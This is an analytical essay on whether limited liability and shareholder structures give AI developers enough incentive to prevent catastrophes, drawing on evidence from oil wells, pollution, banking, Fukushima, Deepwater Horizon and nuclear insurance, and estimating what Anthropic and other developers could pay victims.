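Neither owner in the example counts deaths, or the losses of people who own no shares. Share prices can be a poor guide to these losses. American shares fell by about a third in early 2020 as covid-19 spread and had regained their peak by August, while the pandemic went on to kill millions. Universal ownership raises the most that owners can lose from $2 trillion to $100 trillion. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves out most of what an extinction would destroy.

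### Why fund managers may not act on this incentive

Most people who own the whole market do so through a fund manager, who decides how to vote their shares. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) concludes that we should expect large index fund managers to do very little to push companies to cut their carbon emissions. It gives three reasons. Most emitters are private companies or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds have little influence over them. The funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change. A single manager also runs dozens of funds whose interests conflict.

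Fund managers have even less incentive to intervene than their clients, because they earn only a small fee on the assets they manage. In the example, stopping the early release saves the whole market an expected $100 billion. A manager whose funds held 5 per cent of the market would save its clients $5 billion and, at an annual fee of 0.1 per cent of assets, earn an extra $5 million a year. That would pay for a small team of specialists, but probably not for a long campaign against a $2 trillion company that might move its employees' pension plan to another manager. Competing funds would gain just as much per dollar invested, even if their managers did nothing.

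On the same figures, a manager's clients can have conflicting interests. The company makes up 2 per cent of a fund that tracks the whole market, so the early release adds 0.2 per cent to the fund's value and costs it 0.3 per cent in expected losses. For a technology fund with a fifth of its money in the company, the gain is 2 per cent and the expected loss is less than half of 1 per cent. Any investor with more than about 3 per cent of a portfolio in the company can expect a net gain from the early release. A manager who runs both funds owes a duty to each, and cannot sacrifice the interests of the technology fund's investors to protect other investors.

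The law also limits what a universal owner can demand from a company's directors. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that the directors should have considered the harm Meta did to the rest of its shareholders' portfolios. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that directors may still take some account of diversified shareholders' other holdings, although shareholders cannot make them do so. It points to an older case in which the court let a parent company, Sinclair, take dividends from its subsidiary Sinven even though the payments did not maximise Sinven's value.

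Gordon (2023), in a later article also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, conceded that current institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can engage with market-wide risks, but rejected the idea that corporate law should look only at the single firm, because public companies had both diversified and undiversified owners long before index funds existed. Other investors may have a clearer incentive than index fund managers. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* treats public pension funds as the standard case of a universal owner and finds that managers such as BlackRock fit the idea less well.

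Tallarita's argument applies somewhat differently to AI. Much of the harm from climate change will come decades from now, while a loss of control over AI could ruin a portfolio within weeks, so funds might bear a larger fraction of the harm. But shareholders who want lower emissions can ask for a figure and check it each year, and there is no equally simple measure of whether a developer could still stop its systems. The problem of private and controlled companies is at least as serious for AI, because a few founders control several of the leading developers.

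### What outside owners can vote on

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company, worth about $161 billion, and Google held 13.4 per cent, worth about $147 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All of those shares are Class N, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Investors who bought on the stock exchange received Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the votes because the founders control the rest. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Outside shareholders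 who disagreed with that balance could not outvote the founders.

Investors' main source of leverage is to refuse to buy shares in companies with more than one class of stock, but they have not used it. Such companies made up 41 per cent of those that went public in the United States in 2025, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ritter also found that such technology companies had beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, which helps to explain why investors put up with them.

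Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet (52.9 per cent) and Meta (60.8 per cent), though they own less than a fifth of either company's economic value (Glass Lewis, *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). According to Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, most of the other shareholders at both companies voted in 2026 to give every share the same vote, but the proposals failed because the founders held a majority. No founder has a majority of the votes at Amazon or Microsoft, so a united group of index funds and pension funds would have real power there.

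### Votes on AI risk

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report, and boards can usually ignore the result, though a large vote in favour is embarrassing. Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4 per cent in 2024, 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Support for shareholder proposals of all kinds at about 3,000 large American companies averaged 24 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). A proposal at Microsoft, which holds its meeting in December, won more support in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The statement supports a similar proposal, which goes to a vote on December 8, 2026.

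| Company and year | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how well it checks for human rights abuses, including customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services | Over 26% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | An assessment of the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | 12.3% |
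| Meta, 2026 | The same assessment | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 3.7% |

Founders' votes do not explain these results. If the founders of Alphabet and Meta voted against the proposal on outside data, about a quarter of the other votes at each company supported it, or somewhat more if many outside shareholders did not vote. At Amazon, no founder had enough votes to block a proposal, and the most popular AI proposal still lost by more than four to one.

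The low support is weak evidence against the universal-owner argument, however, because none of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes dealt with whether a company could lose control of its systems. A fund could think a report on training data pointless and still want more caution about catastrophes. Glass Lewis takes the low support to mean that investors will not override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. The votes do show that large funds have not yet used annual meetings to press these three companies hard on AI.

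Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, invests in thousands of companies and is the nearest thing to a universal owner in these campaigns. In June 2026 it announced that it would vote against Alphabet's management and support a proposal for a report on how governments use the company's AI and cloud services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The proposal concerned misuse, specifically surveillance, censorship and the targeting of people. Its more than 40 other backers together managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05 per cent of the company, and did not expect to win.

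Some investors are more worried about wasted money. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, lists on its *Artificial Intelligence* page the proposals it has filed for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Each asks the company to disclose what it earns on its AI spending. In the Amazon proposal, SOC Investment Group (2026) notes that the company's shares fell 7 per cent after it reported third-quarter capital spending nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates. Such pressure could slow the building of data centres, but it could also lead a company to release products sooner or to cut safety research that brings in no revenue.

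Shareholders are also losing some of their ability to raise these questions. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot in the 2026 season. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951, according to the Harvard forum's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none reached a vote. In 2025, when the SEC still reviewed such requests, four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude went on the ballot. The SEC has since moved to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, though Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting them through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

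### Suppliers that are also investors

Several of Anthropic's largest outside owners also sell it computing power, so they profit from its growth as both shareholders and suppliers. Alongside the public offering, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of non-voting shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

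Some of that income doesn't depend on speed. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Those payments stay the same if Anthropic delays a model but could stop if a disaster bankrupted it, so both suppliers have a reason to want Anthropic to survive. Their other income rises with Anthropic's sales. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and those companies keep a fee. Faster growth also brings orders beyond the guaranteed minimum. AMD has a more direct interest in growth, because it agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips.

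Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic and compete with it, and in theory the stakes could make them less eager to race. If Google took business worth $10 billion from Anthropic, it would lose about $1.3 billion on its stake and still gain about $8.7 billion overall, so the stake gives it little reason to compete less.

Suppliers without votes can still have influence through their contracts, which set the conditions for financing and the consequences of unpaid rent. Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The size of the bills may matter more. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve months of September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can afford a delay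 of a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because bills would keep coming due while the revenue meant to pay them did not grow.

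## Evidence from other industries

No frontier developer has yet caused more harm than it could pay for, so economists have to test these predictions in other industries. There, a new law or court ruling has sometimes changed how much some owners could lose without affecting similar companies. If the judgment-proof model is right, owners with more to lose should run safer companies.

### Oil and gas wells in Texas

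An oil well that has stopped producing may leak into groundwater unless someone plugs it. A small driller could avoid the cost of plugging a well by going bankrupt, leaving the state with an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, a form of insurance in which a private company promises to pay the state if the driller does not clean up. The bonds were small, from $25,000 for a firm with ten wells or fewer to $250,000 for one with a hundred or more. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that what a firm paid for its bond depended on its finances and safety record, so careless firms paid more.

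*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the staggered introduction of the bond requirement in Texas to measure its effects. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the regulator assigned the renewal months, so for a year from March 2002 firms with bonds operated alongside similar firms that did not need one yet. About 15 per cent of firms left the industry that year, up from 9 per cent the year before. The exit rate was 28 per cent among the smallest fifth of firms and stayed at 7 per cent among the largest fifth. Output fell by about 5 per cent among the smallest four-fifths, most of which earned less than about $1 million a year. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

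Boomhower's *Online Appendix* also reports large falls in environmental harm:

| Type of harm | All firms | Smallest 80 per cent of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells left by firms that closed, per lease | Down 65% | Down 76% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down 25% | Down 33% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down 69% | Not measured by size of firm |

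The evidence is stronger for orphan wells than for violations and blowouts, which began to fall when the law passed in June 2001, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have prepared early, but something else could also have contributed. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas changed in those two years and found them mostly procedural. Blowouts fell by 51 per cent relative to neighbouring Louisiana, but the margin of error includes a very small fall.

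The large drillers barely changed their behaviour, probably because they could already pay for the damage they were likely to cause. A frontier developer resembles them when the possible harm is a few billion dollars, but it resembles the small drillers when the harm exceeds everything it owns. Part of the improvement among small firms came from the worst ones leaving the market. An insurance rule for AI might likewise drive out reckless start-ups without changing how the leading companies behave.

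Companies can also transfer a risk to a firm with less to lose. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a working paper covering four states, which found that large oil companies transfer their low-value wells to smaller, less profitable firms. The transfers may save money, but they are associated with greater environmental risk. In Texas, the bond requirement shifted wells towards larger firms instead.

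### Pollution by subsidiaries

A parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries, so limited liability protects it too. The American Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of about $43 million per site. Before 1998, courts in about half the country could hold a parent liable for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution if the parent controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, merely had the power to control it. Courts elsewhere required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. The ruling reduced the liability risk for parents with plants in regions that had used those tests and changed little for other parents.

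*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003. Its sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. It compared plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so a bad year for one company or one chemical should not distort the result. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

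Akey and Appel found that plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to modify equipment or processes to reduce pollution, but did not cut back on cheaper measures such as better record keeping. Output and employment did not clearly change, so the extra waste did not come from extra production. If AI companies behaved the same way, a developer whose owners had less to lose would keep releasing models at the same pace and keep its written procedures, but would spend less on the expensive work of making its systems controllable, and outsiders might not notice the change.

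The ruling mattered only if a subsidiary could not pay for its own clean-up, which most owners probably thought unlikely. This may explain why the effect was only 5 to 9 per cent. Akey and Appel report in their summary that the increase was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries and in parents close to financial distress. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk. The theory of gambling for survival predicts this pattern, which suggests that a struggling developer deserves closer attention than a prosperous one.

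One weakness of the study is that companies reported their own emissions, although the government fines them for false reports and not for high figures. When the government audited the data, its estimates were within 3 per cent of the companies' in most industries. A more serious limit is that the study measures routine pollution, which a plant releases every year, so it cannot show how much a company would cut spending on preventing an accident that none of its managers has ever seen.

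### Bankers with more or less to lose

Unlike the previous two studies, which concern companies, *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) concerns the people who ran them. In nineteenth-century New England, a banker's creditors could pursue his household's property, including what his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected the wife's property from these creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two bankers with equally rich wives could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

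Koudijs and colleagues studied banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, delayed admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Recently married bankers may have differed in other ways, such as being younger, but age alone would not explain why the effects were greatest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

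Of these studies, this one comes closest to an AI founder's position, because the people with money at stake also made the decisions. The comparison is still loose, because the bankers stood to lose their household's property in an ordinary bank failure, and they knew that banks failed often. A founder would have to think about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders could lose more than their investment. Under double liability, someone who owned a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and have to pay up to another $100 if the bank failed. Some states let their own banks operate with ordinary limited liability, so researchers can compare banks on either side of a state border.

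These comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they did not. It used nationally chartered banks, which had double liability in both states, to control for differences between the two economies. It found no evidence that double liability made banks hold more cash or capital from 1925 to 1929. During the Depression, however, banks with limited liability lost an average of 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months.

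Anderson and colleagues suggest that double liability gave bank shareholders a reason to be careful, but also promised depositors some extra money after a failure, so they watched the bank less closely and were slower to withdraw. The effect on depositors would matter much less for AI. Most victims of a loss of control would be strangers to the company with nothing to withdraw, so paying them more could not make them less vigilant. Lenders and business customers might monitor the company less, though, if they expected to collect from its owners.

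*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion from a larger sample. It compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Depression. Banks with limited liability were 29 per cent more likely to get into serious trouble, which included closing, being taken over in distress and having to raise emergency capital. Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so that money could not have kept the bank open, and the difference probably came from how the banks behaved.

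The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate and colleagues also found that, in 1928, banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than other banks. The extra risk appeared only when the banks failed, so it may have come from the quality of their loans, which was not visible on their balance sheets, or from gambles they took after their first losses. Anyone comparing the published ratios in 1928 would have concluded that liability made no difference. People could misjudge AI companies in the same way, because safety budgets and published policies are easy to compare but may be poor evidence of whether a company could stop a dangerous system.

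The wider evidence on banks is mixed. Aldunate and colleagues review several earlier studies. One, of US states from 1892 to 1930, found more bank failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer during banking crises. Another, of US counties from 1929 to 1933, found no significant relationship. Together with the Texas and pollution studies, these results make it likely that owners' potential losses affect how careful companies are, but the size of the effect varies a great deal.

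Doubling the owners' losses would also be too little for the largest AI disasters. If the extra liability were based on the market value of the shares, the owners of the $1 trillion developer in the earlier example would have $2 trillion at stake, which is only enough to make them indifferent about buying the $10 billion precaution. If it were based on face value, as it was for banks, it would add almost nothing, because the face value of a modern technology share is usually a tiny fraction of a cent.

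### Fukushima

The harms in these studies happen often enough to be counted. Disasters that threaten to ruin a large company can only be studied as individual cases, and nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved if it had more to lose. The cases are better evidence of who pays afterwards than of how having more to lose changes a company's behaviour.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit and without proof of fault, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for the site. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant at ¥23.4 trillion, nearly 200 times the required security.

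TEPCO could not have paid such a sum and survived. The government created a fund to advance it the money for compensation, and in 2012 took a majority of its voting shares in return for ¥1 trillion. By then TEPCO's shares had lost more than 90 per cent of their value, but its shareholders kept them. Because the company never went bankrupt, its lenders lost nothing. Other nuclear operators must also contribute to the fund, and they pass some of that cost on to their customers through electricity bills.

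Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that it would take until at least fiscal 2050 for the government to recover the money it provided for TEPCO's compensation payments, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Recovery will take 15 years longer if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, because the plan relies partly on selling the government's shares at a profit. No court forced the state to accept this risk, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable for the accident, as The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) notes. Victims also bear some of the loss. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May 2026, according to 财新网's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

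Unlimited liability did little to raise the maximum loss for TEPCO's shareholders, because it applied only to the company. A country that made AI developers liable without limit would get the same result unless it also made their shareholders liable or required the developers to carry much more insurance.

TEPCO's shareholders then sued its executives, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, or nearly $100 billion at the time. The court found that they had put off acting on a 2008 estimate by TEPCO's own staff that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. None of them could have paid more than a tiny fraction of the award. A much smaller one would have deterred them just as much, since it would also have taken everything they owned.

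In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment. It held that the earthquake forecast behind the estimate was not reliable enough for the executives to have foreseen the disaster. The shareholders said they would appeal. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had confirmed the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges of negligence.

The reversal shows a weakness in personal liability for new kinds of disaster. The evidence is nearly always disputed before the first one happens, so an executive can argue that the warnings were too uncertain to justify an expensive shutdown. An AI executive could argue the same after a loss of control, though less convincingly if they had spent years warning the public about that danger. Courts in other countries might also apply a different test.

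### Deepwater Horizon

Unlike TEPCO, BP was able to pay for the damage from its accident. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. American law made offshore operators pay for the clean-up but capped their liability for economic damage at $75 million, unless they had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP agreed not to rely on the cap and promised $20 billion for a compensation fund. By 2018 it put its total cost at about $65 billion before tax.

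BP's shareholders bore most of this cost. The shares lost more than half their value in about two months. BP suspended dividends for three quarters and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets. Its partners in the well and its contractors paid several billion dollars of the cost, and tax deductions passed some of it to the public.

The harm was smaller than BP's market value before the spill, which was more than $150 billion. In the formula, the owners had about as much to lose as the accident would cost, so limited liability should hardly have weakened their incentive to prevent it. Yet in 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent and had made several decisions on the well to save time and money. The legal cap on liability may have made an accident look cheaper than it turned out to be. The people making those decisions also probably gave more weight to the daily cost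 of the rig than to a remote threat to BP's shareholders.

One accident cannot show how often companies with a lot to lose are careless, because nobody hears about the blowouts that BP's caution prevented. But it does show that being able to pay for the damage is not enough to ensure care. An AI developer worth trillions of dollars could still lose control of a system because a team behind schedule skipped a test.

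### The rescues of 2008

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments stepped in before most of the failing companies defaulted on their debts. The insurer AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments and could not meet their demands for cash when house prices fell. On September 16, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In exchange, the government received almost 80 per cent of the company. The government's total commitment to AIG later reached about $182 billion.

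AIG's shareholders lost nearly everything. The banks that had bought its protection fared much better, because the rescue let AIG settle many of those contracts at full value. The government eventually recovered all its money from AIG and made a profit of about $23 billion, and it also profited on the roughly $245 billion it had invested in banks. But taxpayers had carried the risk of a much worse outcome, and nobody compensated the millions of people who lost jobs or homes in the recession.

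Rescues like these may weaken lenders' caution more than shareholders'. AIG's rescue left its shareholders with little, so they had almost as much to fear as they would have had without one. But its creditors learned that the government might pay them in full, and a lender who expects a rescue has less reason to charge a risky firm more. If investors came to see an AI developer as essential to the country, it could borrow cheaply to finance risks that would otherwise worry its lenders.

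Some bank shareholders lost less than AIG's. Many banks repaid the government within a few years, and their shareholders kept the later profits. In those cases the rescue protected owners as well as creditors, which reduced what they could expect to lose in another crisis.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States decided in advance how to divide the cost of a nuclear disaster. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this problem, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065. The act now pays for an accident in layers:

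| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers, from premiums paid by the operator | $500 million |
| Contributions after an accident | The owners of all large reactors, in annual instalments | $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
| Anything more | Nobody in advance; Congress has promised to consider what to do | Not fixed |

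The first two layers total about $16 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. That is about a tenth of the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident. No American accident has yet reached the second layer. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

Under this arrangement, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove negligence, because operators give up most of their legal defences, and compensation does not depend on whether one company survives. But the effect on incentives is weaker than it looks, because the owner of the reactor that failed contributes the same $158 million as the owner of every other reactor. Its additional losses are the reactor itself, higher premiums and the effects of any action regulators take. Friedman's proposal for AI avoids this weakness by making the responsible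 company pay first.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards the nuclear system as a success and proposes something similar for AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, without proof of fault. The law would require it to hold insurance and would cap its liability. Trout argues that a cap does no harm if it is well above what the company could pay. The American nuclear cap does not meet this condition, because several utilities could pay far more than $158 million per reactor, so the act reduces their possible loss.

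Trout also suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make companies build less but probably would not make them spend much more on safety. That may be true of reactors, where engineers have known the main safeguards for decades. It is less plausible for AI, because researchers are still looking for reliable ways to control advanced systems, and a developer with more at stake could usefully spend much more on research and testing.

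The inspections may be the most useful part of the nuclear record. A group of insurers that covers the whole American industry sends its own engineers into plants and shares their recommendations with operators. Since Three Mile Island, the operators have also run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout cites a case in which a utility did not act on the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

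It is hard to know how much of the industry's later safety record came from these inspections, because a powerful federal regulator also oversaw the plants. The operators also had an unusually strong reason to police one another, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies may share that fear, but they compete much more directly than utilities, many of which had a local monopoly when the institute began. An inspector's report on a rival's model could contain commercial secrets as well as safety lessons.

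Sharing the cost would also be harder with so few AI companies. About 95 reactors contribute to the $16 billion American fund. If five frontier developers created a fund of the same size, each would have to promise about $3 billion, which the largest could afford. To cover a $1 trillion disaster, each would have to promise $200 billion, and the disaster might destroy the value of the shares they were relying on to raise the money.

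## What AI companies could pay after a catastrophe

A fund built on promises of $200 billion from each developer works only if the developers still have the money after a disaster. Their share prices mostly reflect expected future profits, which victims could never collect, so high share prices don't show that the developers could pay. Anthropic published its accounts before its listing in November 2026, and they give a good estimate of how large the gap can be between the most that owners could lose and the most that victims could recover.

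### What Anthropic's owners could lose

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) valued it at $1.3 trillion. The two reports probably counted different shares. At the closing price, the higher valuation implies 18 billion shares and the lower one 13.4 billion. Amazon's 14.6 per cent of the outstanding stock was worth $161 billion at the offer price, which implies about 13.3 billion outstanding shares. The lower valuation therefore seems to cover only existing shares, while the higher one probably adds those that employees and others have a right to receive.

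Zinner notes that the price had fallen to $88.91 by the next day's close. That put the company's value at about $1.2 trillion on the smaller share count and $1.6 trillion on the larger. On the larger count, the owners' maximum loss had shrunk by about $400 billion in two days of trading. In the judgment-proof model, that drop would have led the owners to decline the $10 billion precaution in the earlier example, which was worth just over $10 billion to them at the opening price but only $8 billion a day later.

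### What victims could collect from Anthropic

Before the listing, Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The $117 billion it kept from its November share sales brings its cash to roughly $250 billion.

Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, though it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, its accounts showed a larger debt to the noteholders, but no money left the company. The loss therefore does not show that Anthropic would be unable to pay victims.

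Suppliers are more serious competitors for the cash. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its roughly $900 billion in commitments before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A bankrupt American company can abandon a contract that it has not finished performing, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses that generally ranks alongside the victims' claims. The claim shrinks if the supplier can rent the computing capacity to someone else. Other developers might take the capacity immediately if the accident hurt only Anthropic, but suppliers might find few takers if a disaster had turned the public against AI.

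The table assumes that Anthropic goes bankrupt with $250 billion to share out, no secured debts and no insurance.

| Suppliers' claims | Victims' recovery from $100 billion of harm | Victims' recovery from $10 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion (100%) | $250 billion (2.5%) |
| $200 billion | $83 billion (83%) | $245 billion (2.5%) |
| $900 billion | $25 billion (25%) | $229 billion (2.3%) |

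Suppliers' claims could thus reduce compensation for victims of a $100 billion disaster by three-quarters. They would hardly affect compensation after a $10 trillion disaster, because the victims' claims would be so much larger than everyone else's.

Other claims could reduce these amounts. The costs of running a company after it files for bankruptcy are paid before victims' claims, so cloud providers would be paid first if the company kept renting computing capacity to search for copies of an escaped model. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic has also given indemnities (promises to cover other people's losses) with no upper limit. A customer that had to pay its own injured clients might then claim alongside the people the model had harmed directly.

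Delay would cost victims money too. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and an average of about $117 billion a year after that until the end of 2030. If its revenue stopped and it kept making these payments, $250 billion would last about two and a half years, and lawsuits over mass injuries often take longer. The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's money before an ordinary creditor has won its case. Victims might therefore do better if the company went bankrupt soon after the disaster.

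An AI company's revenue could stop quickly after a catastrophe. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little notice. In June 2026 its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business. A frightening accident could therefore ruin the company through lost customers even if it could easily afford the damages.

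The commitments also work much like debt, so they can encourage gambling for survival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weaker than expected. That leaves about a one in ten chance of even slower growth, in which case the shares might be close to worthless and the owners would have little left to protect by delaying a risky release.

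### Why computing and models leave little to sell

Creditors of a bankrupt factory owner can sell the factory. Kahn notes that cloud providers own the data centres and chips that run Anthropic's models, so disaster victims could not claim them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, which went into models, code and experimental results. This was about four times what it spent on computing to serve customers.

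A model would be hard to sell after a loss of control. If it had copied itself outside the company, the buyer would not be getting the only copy. Regulators might forbid the sale, and buyers would worry about causing another disaster. Even a safe model loses much of its value once competitors release better ones, and the researchers who could improve it are free to leave. A sale could also be dangerous, because a bankruptcy trustee must try to get a good price for the creditors, and the highest bidder for a powerful and badly controlled system could be someone who should not have it.

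### The other leading developers

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have more to sell, because they own many of their data centres and make large profits from other businesses. The asset figures below come from their accounts for the end of 2025. Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes.

| Company | Market value | What it could pay with |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $4.4 trillion (June 2026) | Net assets of about $415 billion, with cash and securities of $127 billion |
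| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion (November 2026) | Net assets of about $390 billion, with cash and securities of $89 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $1.95 trillion (November 2026) | About $75 billion raised in June 2026, plus rockets, satellites and data centres |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion (end of 2025) | Net assets of about $217 billion, with cash and securities of $82 billion |
| Anthropic | $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion (November 2026) | Cash of about $250 billion |
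| OpenAI | $852 billion (March 2026) | Part of the $122 billion that investors promised in the same funding round |

A healthy company can pay more than its net assets because it can also draw on future earnings. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so it could meet a $100 billion judgment from a year's earnings. BP similarly paid for its oil spill over several years. If a company is bankrupt, its net assets overstate what it can pay, because specialised equipment sells for little when the owner has to sell and the main users of that equipment are in trouble.

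Any of the six could pay for a $1 billion accident. If the accident cost $100 billion, Alphabet and Microsoft could pay and keep operating, and Meta probably could with some difficulty. Anthropic has enough cash if its customers stay. OpenAI and SpaceX might have to raise money, which investors would provide only if they still believed in the business. After a $10 trillion disaster, Alphabet's net assets would cover at most about 4 per cent of victims' losses, and Anthropic's cash at most 2.5 per cent. Even if all six shared the bill, as Friedman's proposal would require, they might have only about $1.5 trillion. Their combined market value is about $14 trillion, but a disaster of that size would destroy much of it. The companies would pay nothing after an extinction, because no one would be left to claim.

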